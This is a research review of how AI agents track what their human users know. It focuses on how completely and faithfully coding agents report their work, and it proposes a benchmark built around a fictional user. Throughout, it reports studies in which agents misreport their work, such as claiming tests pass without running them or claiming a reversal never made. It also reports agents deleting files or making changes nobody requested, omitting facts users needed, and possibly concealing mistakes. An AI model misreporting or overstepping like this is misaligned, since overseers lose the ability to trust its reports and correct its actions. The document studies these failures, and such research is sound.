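The private goals raise a different problem, because tasks that include them test conflicting incentives as well as knowledge. In one example, the team wanted the fridge open, but one agent's private goal was to have it closed. That agent announced that it would close the fridge, and did. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a failure to consider how teammates would react, but the agent may have preferred its own goal.

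More messages would not solve all these problems. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), which also studied teams of language models with unequal information, found that teams recovered more easily from noise than from irrelevant or low-quality information. An agent with one message left has to know which fact its partner lacks and will need soonest.

All the partners in EnactToM were AI agents. A person might have asked which cabinet to use, or received the message and forgotten it. The benchmark therefore cannot show how well these models would keep a human partner informed.

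### Does a partner model help when the partner is a person?

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people play a fast-moving burger-making computer game with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. In half the games, the agent had a theory of mind module. At regular intervals, the module used the person's past actions and messages to describe their habits, such as a preference for urgent orders, and suggested how the agent should adapt.

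Each person played three games with each version of the agent. The researchers also varied who could send messages. These are the average best scores of the 68 people whose data they kept:

| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

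The module made no significant difference to the scores, but people felt slightly better understood by the agent that had it. Feeling understood is weak evidence of an accurate partner model, because Maya might feel just as well understood by an agent that agreed with her that the copying was over.

In an earlier check with a fixed computer partner instead of people, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, because each version played only ten games and scores varied widely. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

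Scores were lowest when both partners could send messages. Most people sent fewer than one per game, and many said writing messages added to their workload and the agent's messages were hard to follow while cooking. Maya is under less time pressure, but reading a message still takes some attention, so it makes sense to leave out facts she doesn't need.

The study's main limitation as a test of partner models is that both partners could see the whole kitchen and everything the other was doing. The module could infer habits and intentions, but there were no missed updates or unnoticed side effects for it to track. The study therefore can't show whether knowing what a person has missed helps an agent.

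*Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used recorded games from MindCraft, in which players really did lack information because each had only part of a recipe. Neural networks had to predict which steps a player lacked and which steps the partner lacked, a task called collaborative plan acquisition.

Earlier work had suggested that a network did better if it was first trained on the questions that players answered during the game, such as whether their partner knew how to make blue wool. Bortoletto and colleagues found no significant benefit. Without this training, their network scored an F1 of 57.6 out of 100 on a player's own missing steps and 56.2 on the partner's. With training on all three kinds of question, it scored 57.1 and 56.6. A better way of representing the recipes roughly doubled the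 score on a player's own missing steps.

Bortoletto and colleagues then gave the network the players' actual answers instead of what it had learned from them. This barely changed its scores, although an older network improved at predicting the partner's missing steps. They conclude that the networks had probably learned patterns in the data unrelated to anyone's mental state.

The answers may also have been accurate but not very useful for this task. Knowing that a partner can make blue wool doesn't help much in working out which other steps they lack. The networks had no live partner and sent no messages, so the study doesn't test whether an agent with a better partner model would choose better things to say.

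Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, came closer to testing this. They had 27 people cook steak dinners with a simulated robot, and blacked out the parts of the kitchen each person's character could not see. One version of the robot assumed the person knew everything. The other accounted for their limited view and could change its route to show them something. For example, it might walk beside the person for three steps so they could see it was carrying an onion, or delay picking up a plate until they could see it happen.

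In one of two kitchen layouts, people who worked with the second robot had a smaller gap between what they had seen and the kitchen's true state. They also interrupted their actions less often, for instance to put down meat after finding the grill full. In the other layout, neither difference was significant, probably because the whole kitchen was easy to see from its central island. This fits Favier and colleagues' rule that a robot does not need to tell its partner what the partner will see anyway.

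The drop in interruptions is better evidence than the knowledge gap, because it reflects what people did. Hsu and colleagues calculated the gap from what had been in view and did not ask people what they believed. Some participants also found the robot's detours confusing, so showing people information has drawbacks, as telling them does. A coding agent cannot walk into its user's view and depends mostly on its written reports to inform the user.

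## Do coding agents' reports tell users what was changed and what went wrong?

After a coding agent has worked alone for several hours, the user usually returns to a message describing what it did. Few people also read all the changed files and the command history, so most of what the user knows about the work is what the agent chose to report. Another agent that takes over the work may depend on the same message.

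The agent's report is also its best evidence of what the user has had a chance to learn. If Maya's agent ends the day by writing only that the copying is going well, it can tell from that message that she still hasn't heard about the deleted export files.

### How much can a reader recover from the reports?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, built a test called CTXGAP to answer this. They used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. In each task, a coding agent received four instructions in turn: investigate without editing, implement a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each instruction, the researchers did the following:

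1. A language model went through the full record of the work so far, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. It listed facts about the state of the task, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks.
2. The model turned a sample of the more important facts into questions with reference answers.
3. A fresh copy of the model answered each question three times from the user's instructions and the agent's reports alone, and three times from the full record.
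4. A judge, also a language model, gave each answer full, half or no credit.

Some kinds of fact were more likely than others to become questions, so Xu and colleagues weighted each question by the number of facts it stood for:

weight = facts of that kind ÷ questions about that kind

If the model listed 30 failures and wrote questions about ten of them, each of those questions counted three times. The researchers kept 4,799 questions after dropping 56, nearly all because the reader couldn't answer them even from the full record.

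| What the reader received | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Full terminal text | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The agents could have supplied most of what was missing. When Xu and colleagues copied an agent's session and asked the copy the questions, it scored 93.6%. A user could also learn more by reading everything in the terminal, but that was about four times as much text and still left out a good deal.

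The gap remained in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the fault. At the end of those tasks, the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, even though the last instruction had explicitly asked about remaining risks.

One of the missing facts was a risk created by the agent's fix to Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had worked out that the fix could affect sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then opened the site on another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out. The reader failed the question about this risk all three times with the reports alone, and answered it correctly all three times with the full record. A developer relying on the reports would have had no reason to test for the error.

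Another omission looks harmless. While working on the testing tool pytest, an agent temporarily removed its own changes to see how the tests behaved without them. The command removed the changes but failed before running any tests. The agent restored its work from a backup, tried again and reported only the eventual results. By then the files were restored, and the user didn't need to do anything. CTXGAP counts both this omission and the one in Django.

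Xu and colleagues tried to separate useful facts from the rest by having two language models label 200 questions. On the 125 questions that both models labeled relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the reader scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record, a gap nearly as large as before. They also gave a model acting as supervisor one extra fact and asked for its next instruction. The instruction changed 18.9 percentage points more often when the fact was missing from the reports than when the supervisor already had it, although there was less evidence that the new instruction used the fact.

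No people took part as readers or supervisors. A person might do worse than a model if they skimmed or forgot the reports, or better if they already knew the project and looked at the changed code. The 52% therefore measures what the reports contain, not what users know. It also depends on which facts a model selected for the questions. The same model, HY4-preview, ran the agents, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. However, when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same recordings with a DeepSeek model in all the measuring roles, the gap was 39.8 points instead of 40.7.

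### Mentioned, but not explained

The reports mentioned some of the missing facts, but without enough detail. Two people examined 195 facts from the gap and judged whether the report mentioned each one and whether it gave enough detail to answer the question. After weighting, one person attributed 55% of the gap to facts mentioned without enough detail and 42% to facts not mentioned, while the other attributed 59% and 34%. Given the margins of error, the share mentioned without enough detail could be slightly less than half.

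In one Django task, for example, the agent wrote two test scripts, one to record the settings that a database program received and another to try the connection with and without a password. Its report mentioned testing with a fake version of the database program, but a reader could not tell from the report which scripts existed or what each one did.

An agent that marks a subject as "reported" after any mention will therefore overestimate what its partner knows. If Maya's agent wrote that it "cleaned up old files to free disk space", it would have mentioned the deletion, but Maya would still believe that the export files were there.

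Xu and colleagues also tested adding a sentence to reports. Adding only a mention of the subject to 99 reports made no detectable difference to scores. Reports with added evidence from the record scored 18.9 points higher than those with only a mention, but the researchers knew the answer when they picked the evidence. The gain was 13.8 points without the 11 cases in which the added text closely resembled the reference answer.

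Rewriting the reports at about the same total length improved them. A model with access to the full record rewrote the reports for 129 points in the tasks, and the score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model which kinds of fact to concentrate on made almost no difference (75.7%). These scores come from a separate experiment and aren't comparable with the 52.0% above.

Extra length helped only when the writer was told what to include. In another experiment, appending an ordinary summary of about 1,600 characters left the score almost unchanged, at 52%. Appending a summary of about 5,700 characters that targeted the kinds of facts usually missing from reports raised the score to 69%. Without such directions, agents seem to choose mostly the same facts again.

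### Why counting actions shows little

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a different measure and found a much lower figure. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, they examined SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. For the 5,115 sessions with both a final report and a log of actions, they matched each claim in the report to an action in the log. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions.

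This number depends mostly on how long the report is relative to the session. The median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and each claim could match only one action. At those lengths, a report can match at most 6.8% of the actions, however well the agent chooses what to write. If an agent edits 12 files and accurately reports that it renamed a function everywhere, the measure counts one action as reported and 11 as omitted. Many of the actions counted as omitted are searches and file reads that few users would want to hear about.

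Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also treated only the last message of a session as its report, but a developer who had been reading along would have seen the earlier messages. In CTXGAP, the reader scored more than twice as high when given all the reports instead of only the latest.

A report that refers to 9% of an agent's actions might cover everything that matters, or it might leave out the one deletion the user would have objected to. To find out which, researchers have to ask about particular facts, as Xu and colleagues did.

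The session study's other main finding would be more worrying if it held up. The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. A user who has read the plan already expects those steps to have happened, so such a report would confirm a false belief. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, such as reading or writing, and calculated:

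drift = share of the report's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

But this measure partly guarantees the result. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the drift can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. This must explain some of the strong relationship, and it is unclear how much is left to explain.

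### False statements

Some reports leave the user worse informed than no report would. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims in 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat with the record of the work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

To see what kinds of claims these were, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Other agents had real evidence but applied it to the wrong thing. After sending off a fix, one said the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run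 on the previous version.

Clearing up such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. These averages cover only the problems that somebody caught. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, an agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. A user who believed this would have had no reason to challenge it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a taxonomy of safety failures by coding agents, describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorized configuration change when it had not.

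An agent with an accurate partner model can still make a false report. If it believes the plugin works and says so, it is right to expect that the user will believe it too. Such an agent needs a better way to check its own work.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes from 20,574 real sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total rate of problems fell, so misreporting may only have declined more slowly than coding mistakes did.

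Checking reports for false claims is becoming practical. Yang and colleagues' detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and reads the report alongside the record, found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. But an agent can pass such a check by saying very little. Maya's agent, for example, could write "Work on the migration is continuing." Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour omission.

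### Changes that nobody asked for

An unnoticed side effect is the hardest case for a user, because nothing prompts them to ask about it. Researchers can find side effects by comparing the state before and after the agent's work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 office tasks that works this way. In its opening example, an agent tells a traveller that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking record is unchanged. The benchmark compares the final records with those a correct run would leave, so it can catch extra changes as well as missing ones. In 12.1% of failed runs, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, such as editing the wrong record.

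*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured unrequested changes by coding agents on tasks built from 115 real projects. GPT-5 was run in two open-source agent programs, smolagents and OpenHands. On tasks that involved moving, adding or deleting files, it deleted files it had not been told to delete in 24% of runs with smolagents and 16.5% with OpenHands. On tasks that involved writing a function, it deleted nothing in either program. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also deleted nothing on the writing tasks, but it made unnecessary changes to the software environment in 9.8% of runs. Both models date from 2025.

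One of the paper's headline figures is that agents altered the user's own input in 50.5% of cases. This figure is for GPT-5 with smolagents on the writing tasks, where the measure counts only changes to a function's docstring (the comment describing what it does). Many such edits are presumably trivial. The paper calls some of the changes "silent", but none of its 11 measures covers whether the agent told the user about them.

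Out-of-date documents can also cause side effects. Many developers keep standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what agents do when this file no longer matches the project. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. The agent had treated an old instruction as what the developer still wanted. With one extra sentence of instruction, Codex CLI never rewrote existing code, and both it and Claude Code reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

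In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public complaints about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Nobody described noticing the problem before the agent acted. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only once there was damage.

In one incident, Claude Code tried to move some folders, and when the move failed, it deleted the originals, destroying five project directories that had no backup. In another, a user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits they hadn't requested. The agent stopped editing but then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without first checking whether there was any.

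A better partner model could have helped only in some of these cases. The agent that deleted the five directories had the command in its history and could have reported it at once. In another incident, an agent ran a command that wrote an invisible character into a file, and the damaged file had spread to the backups by the time anyone noticed days later. The agent probably hadn't noticed the damage either, so it couldn't have reported it.

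Yan chose well-documented incidents and was the only person to code them, so the counts don't show how often such incidents happen. Like other public incident records, they also leave out side effects that nobody discovered. Tang and colleagues found that agents had gone beyond the request in 10.2% of problem episodes, but this figure also leaves out undiscovered side effects, because an episode counted only if the developer objected.

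### Why did the agent leave it out?

Suppose Maya's agent finishes its report without mentioning that it deleted the export files. It may have wrongly assumed that she saw the deletion. It may know that she didn't, but have left it out to keep the report short or because it considers the files unimportant. Or it may be concealing a mistake. The report would look the same in every case, but only the first explanation involves an error in the partner model.

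Agents answered 93.6% of CTXGAP's questions when asked, so losing track of facts does not explain most omissions. Length explains only part of the remaining omissions, because a rewriter recovered about eight points without using more space.

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, offers a closer look at a single kind of omission. Each of 100 artificial logs showed an agent making a narrow database query, which returned, and then a broader one, which never did. The log ended with a question from the user that only the broader query could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at a low reasoning setting, had to write the reply:

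| Instruction | Didn't mention the missing result | Mentioned it but answered with the old data | Said it could not answer yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Add a structured record with a place for unresolved items | 70 | 26 | 4 |

A language model sorted the replies. The last column is unreliable because Rocchia agreed with the model on only 11 of the 15 replies he checked from that category. His checks did support the model's distinction between replies that mentioned the missing result and replies that left it out.

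When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had failed to return, it said yes for all 110 logs tested. Omissions fell from 73 to 9 when the model was instructed to be honest, although the instruction contained no new information about the user. This drop is hard to explain if the model had left out failures because it thought the user already knew about them. But it doesn't prove that the model had been hiding anything, because the instruction may have made it check the log more carefully or lowered its threshold for what to mention. The model also had no mistake of its own to hide, since it was describing actions in a log written for the test.

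Whenever the reply did not mention the missing result, the structured record did not either, and in 70 of the 100 logs the model wrote in the record that nothing remained open. If an agent's report has a heading for "open issues", the agent may therefore confidently write "none" under it even when issues remain.

Paired cases that differ only in what the user knows, like those suggested for mistaken requests, would also show whether a partner model is responsible for an omission. None of these studies used them. In CTXGAP, for instance, the user only ever gave the same four instructions. With Maya's agent, researchers could copy the session just before the final report and create three versions of the history:

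- Maya has replied to a notice about the deletion.
- The agent has posted the notice, and the channel shows that she hasn't opened it.
- The agent has posted nothing.

An agent that keeps track of what she knows should mention the deletion in the second and third versions, and can leave it out of the first. If it mentions the deletion only when it has posted nothing, it is again treating a posted notice as a received one. If it mentions the deletion every time, it may simply list all deletions. If it never mentions the deletion, its beliefs about Maya are probably not the reason, and the researchers can change one other thing at a time:

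| Possible reason for the omission | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Allow a much longer report | The deletion appears |
| A judgement that the files don't matter | Show the agent that Tom's dashboard reads them | The deletion appears |
| Concealment | Make a colleague's script responsible for the deletion | The agent reports the colleague's deletion but not its own |

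The test for concealment is the least certain. An agent might report a colleague's deletion because it was unexpected, but omit its own because it considered that deletion part of a routine clean-up. Researchers could reduce this doubt by comparing a deletion Maya allowed with one she had forbidden. The forbidden deletion clearly matters more to her, so if an agent reported only the permitted one, the omission would be hard to explain by brevity or relevance.

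They could also ask a copy of the agent whether Maya knows about the deletion. If it says she does, it has misjudged what she knows. If it says she doesn't, it left the deletion out for another reason, though the question may have first made it consider what she knows. An agent concealing the deletion might also answer falsely, so the changes in its reports are better evidence than its answers.

CTXGAP already contains most of what a larger version of this check would need. Xu and colleagues know which questions a reader can answer from the reports, and they have copies of the agents' sessions. They could ask each copy which questions someone who had read only its reports would answer correctly. An agent that always predicted failure would be right roughly half the time, so a much higher score would show that it knew what its reports had left out.

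## How should a test over a long task be built and scored?

An agent's reports are only one source of what its user knows. Maya also hears things in meetings, looks at settings pages and forgets some of what she has read. A full test of a partner model therefore has to compare the agent's predictions of what a person knows with that person's own answers, on a task long enough for some of those answers to go out of date.

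### Do existing benchmarks for long tasks do this?

No published benchmark seems to test whether an agent keeps an accurate model of what its human partner knows over a long task. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* reviews 34 multi-turn conversation benchmarks. Twenty of them test whether a model recalls facts and events, and 11 test whether it gives the latest value after an update. Only two, including FANToM, test whether it tracks what an absent participant missed. None tests whether an agent remembers from one session to the next which arrangements the user accepted. The paper adds a benchmark for that, but it covers what the user has agreed to, not what the user knows.

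In other long-task benchmarks, the agent acts in a simulated world that changes around it. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had assistants look after someone's insurance, housing and work for 60 simulated days. It scored whether the assistant opened a relevant record, identified the problem, had the evidence for it, was in time, acted, and got the right result. None of these six scores covers what the user knows. The best system succeeded on 61.6% of the problems. About half of all failures came after the assistant had obtained every key fact in time, so more information alone would not have prevented them.

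*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with and without a correction partway through. In 52 of 360 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded without the correction and failed with it. The reverse happened in 20 pairs. The correction went to the agent, so the comparison measures how well an agent handles an update, not whether it realizes that someone else missed one.

The benchmarks *HorizonBench* (2026) and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) change the user's preferences over time, and *BeliefShift* (2026) changes the user's beliefs and opinions. All 25 models in *HorizonBench* chose the user's outdated preferences more often than random errors would explain. But people normally know their own current preferences, whereas Maya's project changed without her knowing.

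The closest match is *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (2026), in which an agent about to join a group reads the group's history and writes a brief on what the members have said they believe and where they misunderstand each other. This tests the agent's understanding of the group before it starts work, but not whether it keeps that understanding up to date as its own actions change the facts.

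### Planting the gaps

The test described here is invented. It reuses the database migration, with a volunteer playing Maya and a real agent doing the work. Maya gives her instructions at 9:00, exchanges a few messages with the agent, and leaves the project from 10:00 until 15:30. Three things change while she is away:

- At 10:30 the hosting company posts a notice in the project channel that tonight's backup will start at 20:00 instead of midnight. The agent reads it, and the channel shows that Maya hasn't opened it.
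- At 11:20 the agent raises the time limit for a query from 30 seconds to 300. Maya last looked at the settings page at 9:00.
- At 14:00 the agent runs a clean-up script supplied by the researchers. It deletes the old export files, which nobody asked for, and prints their names, so the agent has evidence of what it did.

The test also needs facts that Maya knows, or an agent could do well by assuming that she is always out of date. It includes seven of these control facts. The agent told her four of them before 10:00, and she replied. She saw the other three on the settings page, and they haven't changed.

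When Maya comes back, she answers ten questions from memory, one for each fact, before reading anything the agent sent while she was away. This way, its messages can't affect her answers. Each volunteer answers only once, because a question can prompt people to go and check. Half the volunteers could instead answer after reading the agent's messages. Comparing the two halves would show how much the messages conveyed.

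The test should be scored against the volunteers' answers rather than what the researchers planned for them to believe. Planting a false belief, as in the Minecraft missions with the reversed legend, makes it likely but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers still need to ask volunteers what they know, even with a record of what each one opened. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded the screens of ten developers working with a coding agent, warns that an open window or a scrolling page doesn't prove that anyone was paying attention.

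The new date for the switch isn't one of the ten, because the agent has no evidence of it. The researchers could check separately whether the agent admits that Maya may know things it doesn't.

### Questioning copies of the agent

A question about Maya might prompt the agent to tell her about the files, so the researchers question a copy of the agent instead, as in CTXGAP. They save the agent's session at 15:30, question a copy started from that save, and then discard the copy. The original agent continues its work without seeing the questions.

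This seems to work reliably. Xu and colleagues checked 86 copies and found that each had the same message history as the original. None of the copies ran a command or changed a file while answering.

Each fact needs two questions, one about what is true and one about what Maya would say. They should go to separate copies of the agent, since a copy that has just stated the current time limit might be more likely to attribute it to Maya. The question about the truth is the control, since a copy whose own information is out of date could be right by accident when it predicts that Maya would say "30 seconds".

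It is harder to decide whether the copies should be allowed to open files. Copies without access show only what the agent has in its context window, so an agent that keeps notes on its user in a file would look worse than it is. Running some copies without file access and others with read-only access would remove the need to choose, at little extra cost.

The researchers also record what the original agent tells Maya unprompted. They count every message it sends while she is away, and its reply when she returns and writes only "I'm back." Once she asks about a fact, anything the agent then says about it does not count.

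Good predictions and good actions don't always go together. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) compared models' choices with their written tables of who believed what. A small model made 145 correct choices, and its table contained at least one error every time. At 26 decision points, Gemini's table was entirely correct but its choice was wrong. If an agent says nothing, an extra run in which it receives an exact record of what Maya has seen would help show whether it had misjudged what she knew. EnactToM includes a similar control run with full information.

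### Two simple baselines

Suppose Maya gets seven of the ten questions right. In her three wrong answers, she says that the backup starts at midnight, the time limit is 30 seconds and the export files are still on the disk.

Any agent should at least do better than two simple rules: that the user knows everything the agent knows, and that she knows only what someone has told her or posted in a channel she can read.

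| Facts | Maya's answers | Rule: she knows all that the agent knows | Rule: she knows only what was said to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 that the agent told her | Right | Knows | Knows |
| 3 that she saw for herself | Right | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Start of the backup | Wrong | Knows | Knows |
| Time limit for a query | Wrong | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Old export files | Wrong | Knows | Doesn't know |

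The two rules give different answers only for the five facts that nobody told her. The second rule correctly scores her as not knowing about changes she missed, such as those to the time limit and the files, while the first is right about facts she found out for herself. A test with only one of these kinds of fact would make one rule look much better than it is.

Both rules get the unopened notice wrong, so that fact tests whether an agent distinguishes posting a notice from its being read. Both rules correctly handle the four facts that the agent told her, so passing on those facts is little evidence of an agent's ability. The ledger built by Qian and colleagues is a stronger baseline than either rule because it would get the unopened notice right.

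### Scoring the ten facts

Four measures are more informative than the most obvious score, the share of Maya's answers that the agent predicts correctly. An agent that assumes she knows the truth gets 70% on that score but finds none of the three gaps in her knowledge.

**Accuracy on diverging facts** counts only the questions that Maya got wrong:

accuracy on diverging facts = wrong answers that the agent predicted ÷ all wrong answers

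The agent has to name the answer its human partner will give, not just predict that it will be wrong. For the time limit, the agent has to give an answer like "30 seconds" rather than "she doesn't know".

**Precision and recall** apply to alerts, meaning facts that the agent raises with Maya unprompted:

precision = alerts about facts she had wrong ÷ all alerts

recall = facts she had wrong that the agent raised ÷ all facts she had wrong

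**The Brier score** is for agents that state probabilities. For each fact, the copy gives a probability p that Maya will answer correctly. The outcome o is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't:

Brier score = the average of (p − o)² over all the facts

Zero is perfect. An agent that is certain and always wrong scores 1.

Here are the invented results for four agents. Each raises exactly the facts that it thinks Maya doesn't know, and the first three are always certain:

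| Agent | All answers predicted | Accuracy on diverging facts | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she knows the truth | 70% | 0% | No alerts | 0% | 0.30 |
| Assumes she knows only what was said | 40% | 0% | 40% | 67% | 0.40 |
| Assumes she knows nothing and explains everything | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Tracks what she has seen | 80% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.11 |

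In this example the agent is right about all ten facts, so the first row also shows the result of assuming that she knows everything the agent knows.

The agent that explains everything finds all three gaps, but it also raises seven facts Maya already knew. Its accuracy on diverging facts is still zero, because it treats her as having no belief about the time limit when she is sure of the wrong one.

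The last agent correctly predicts that she will say "30 seconds" and will say the files are still there. It wrongly expects her to know about the backup, because she usually reads notices within the hour, and it needlessly raises one fact she had seen for herself. It predicts only one more answer correctly than the agent that assumes she knows the truth, yet it finds two of the three gaps in her knowledge, so a single accuracy figure over all the facts is a poor summary.

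To get its Brier score, suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to six of the facts that Maya knows and 0.4 to the one it needlessly raises. It gives 0.2 to the time limit and to the files, and 0.8 to the backup:

(6 × 0.01 + 0.36 + 2 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.114

More than half of this comes from its confidence about the backup. An agent that used only Maya's average of about 70% correct on such questions, and so gave every fact a probability of 0.7, would score 0.21. A good partner model has to score below 0.21, not just below the 0.30 of an agent that always predicts with certainty that she knows.

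### Making caution and silence equally unrewarding

Which of the two mistakes matters more depends on the fact in question, so precision and recall should be reported separately, not combined into one number that gives them equal weight. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, also separates the two mistakes, calling them "false passivity" and "unwarranted intervention".

Maya's reaction to an alert shouldn't decide whether it was needed. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) points out that dismissing an alert doesn't prove it was wrong. Maya may dismiss one because she is busy or doesn't see why the files matter. Her answers at 15:30 are better evidence because she gave them before she saw the alert.

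Paired sessions, like those suggested for testing reports, can remove the reward for a blanket policy altogether. The agent gets credit only if it does the right thing both when Maya has replied to the notice about the backup and when she hasn't opened it:

pair score = (1 if it leaves out the fact she knows, otherwise 0) × (1 if it raises the fact she missed, otherwise 0)

An agent that always speaks scores zero, and so does one that never speaks.

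*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* scored agents this way on proposals that a user had either accepted or ignored. An agent had to act on the accepted proposal and ask about the ignored one. No combination of model and memory system got more than 23% of the pairs right. Even when given the whole conversation, the four models got only 3% to 14% right.

The same experiments suggest that labels could help. Qwen3.8-Flash got 9% of the pairs right when it received only the text of the proposals, and 34% when a label also showed whether the user had accepted each one. Maya's agent might benefit from a similar label on each fact, such as "posted but not opened". Labels wouldn't help every model, though, since Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero even with them.

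### How long does the agent take to notice?

On a day-long task, a correct alert can still come too late. Two delays matter, and both start when the agent has evidence of the gap. The first ends when a copy of the agent predicts Maya's mistake, and the second ends when the agent itself tells her.

Suppose the agent changes the time limit from 30 to 300 seconds at 11:20. A copy of the agent questioned at 12:00 predicts that Maya would say the limit is 300 seconds, and a copy questioned at 13:30 predicts she would say 30. So between 40 and 130 minutes after the change, the agent noticed that Maya didn't know about it. Questioning more copies would narrow that range without disturbing anyone. If the agent first mentions the new limit to Maya at 14:50, the delay before the alert is 210 minutes, and for at least the last 80 of those it could have predicted her mistake.

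Delays are easiest to interpret alongside the share of gaps the agent found, because an average delay leaves out the gaps it missed and can make a poor agent look quick. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast agents reacted to events on simulated websites, such as a new job posting. With the same waiting tool, GPT-4o had a median reaction time of 23 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for GPT-5.4. But these times covered only successful tasks, and GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks while GPT-5.4 completed 75%. Differences in server speed could also have contributed to the gap in reaction times.

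*SentinelBench* also included 20 tasks in which the awaited event never happened. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of these when it had a tool that watched for changes. With a tool that only paused for a set time, it sometimes gave up early and so succeeded on only 70%. A test of partner models also needs quiet stretches, in which nothing changes and a good agent has nothing to raise.

The partner model itself can go out of date when Maya catches up. If she opens the notice at 16:00, the agent should stop treating the backup as something she doesn't know. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) has a formula for this kind of updating, designed for agents that keep track of a text-based game:

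score = coverage × (1 − staleness)

Coverage is the share of new facts that the agent recorded correctly, and staleness is the share of its recorded beliefs that the new evidence contradicts. Suppose Maya's messages reveal four things that she now knows. The agent records three of them, and one of the ten beliefs in its partner model is out of date. Its coverage is 0.75 and its staleness is 0.1, so it would score 0.75 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.68.

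### Can a simulated user stand in for Maya?

A language model playing Maya would cost far less than a volunteer and could repeat the day hundreds of times, but ordinary simulated users remember almost everything. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory generally made little difference.

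Actually restricting the model's memory helped more. The researchers made the model choose what to store in four slots and answer from those alone. This brought its scores closer to people's, though it didn't always forget the same things people did.

That difference is a serious problem for a test of false beliefs. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) had 201 people listen to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, and answer questions about them. People got 46.7% of the questions completely right. Some of the simulated users had similar overall scores, but none found the same questions difficult as people did.

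Most of the models erred by failing to select true statements, whereas people also accepted false ones. When a passage went on to describe a second, similar thing, people accepted false statements more often (14.4% of the time, up from 10.9%), but the typical model only missed more of the true ones. In the database example, a simulated Maya would say that she can't remember the time limit, while a real one might confidently give another server's limit. The volunteers answered immediately after listening, so the study doesn't show what people would misremember after a day of meetings.

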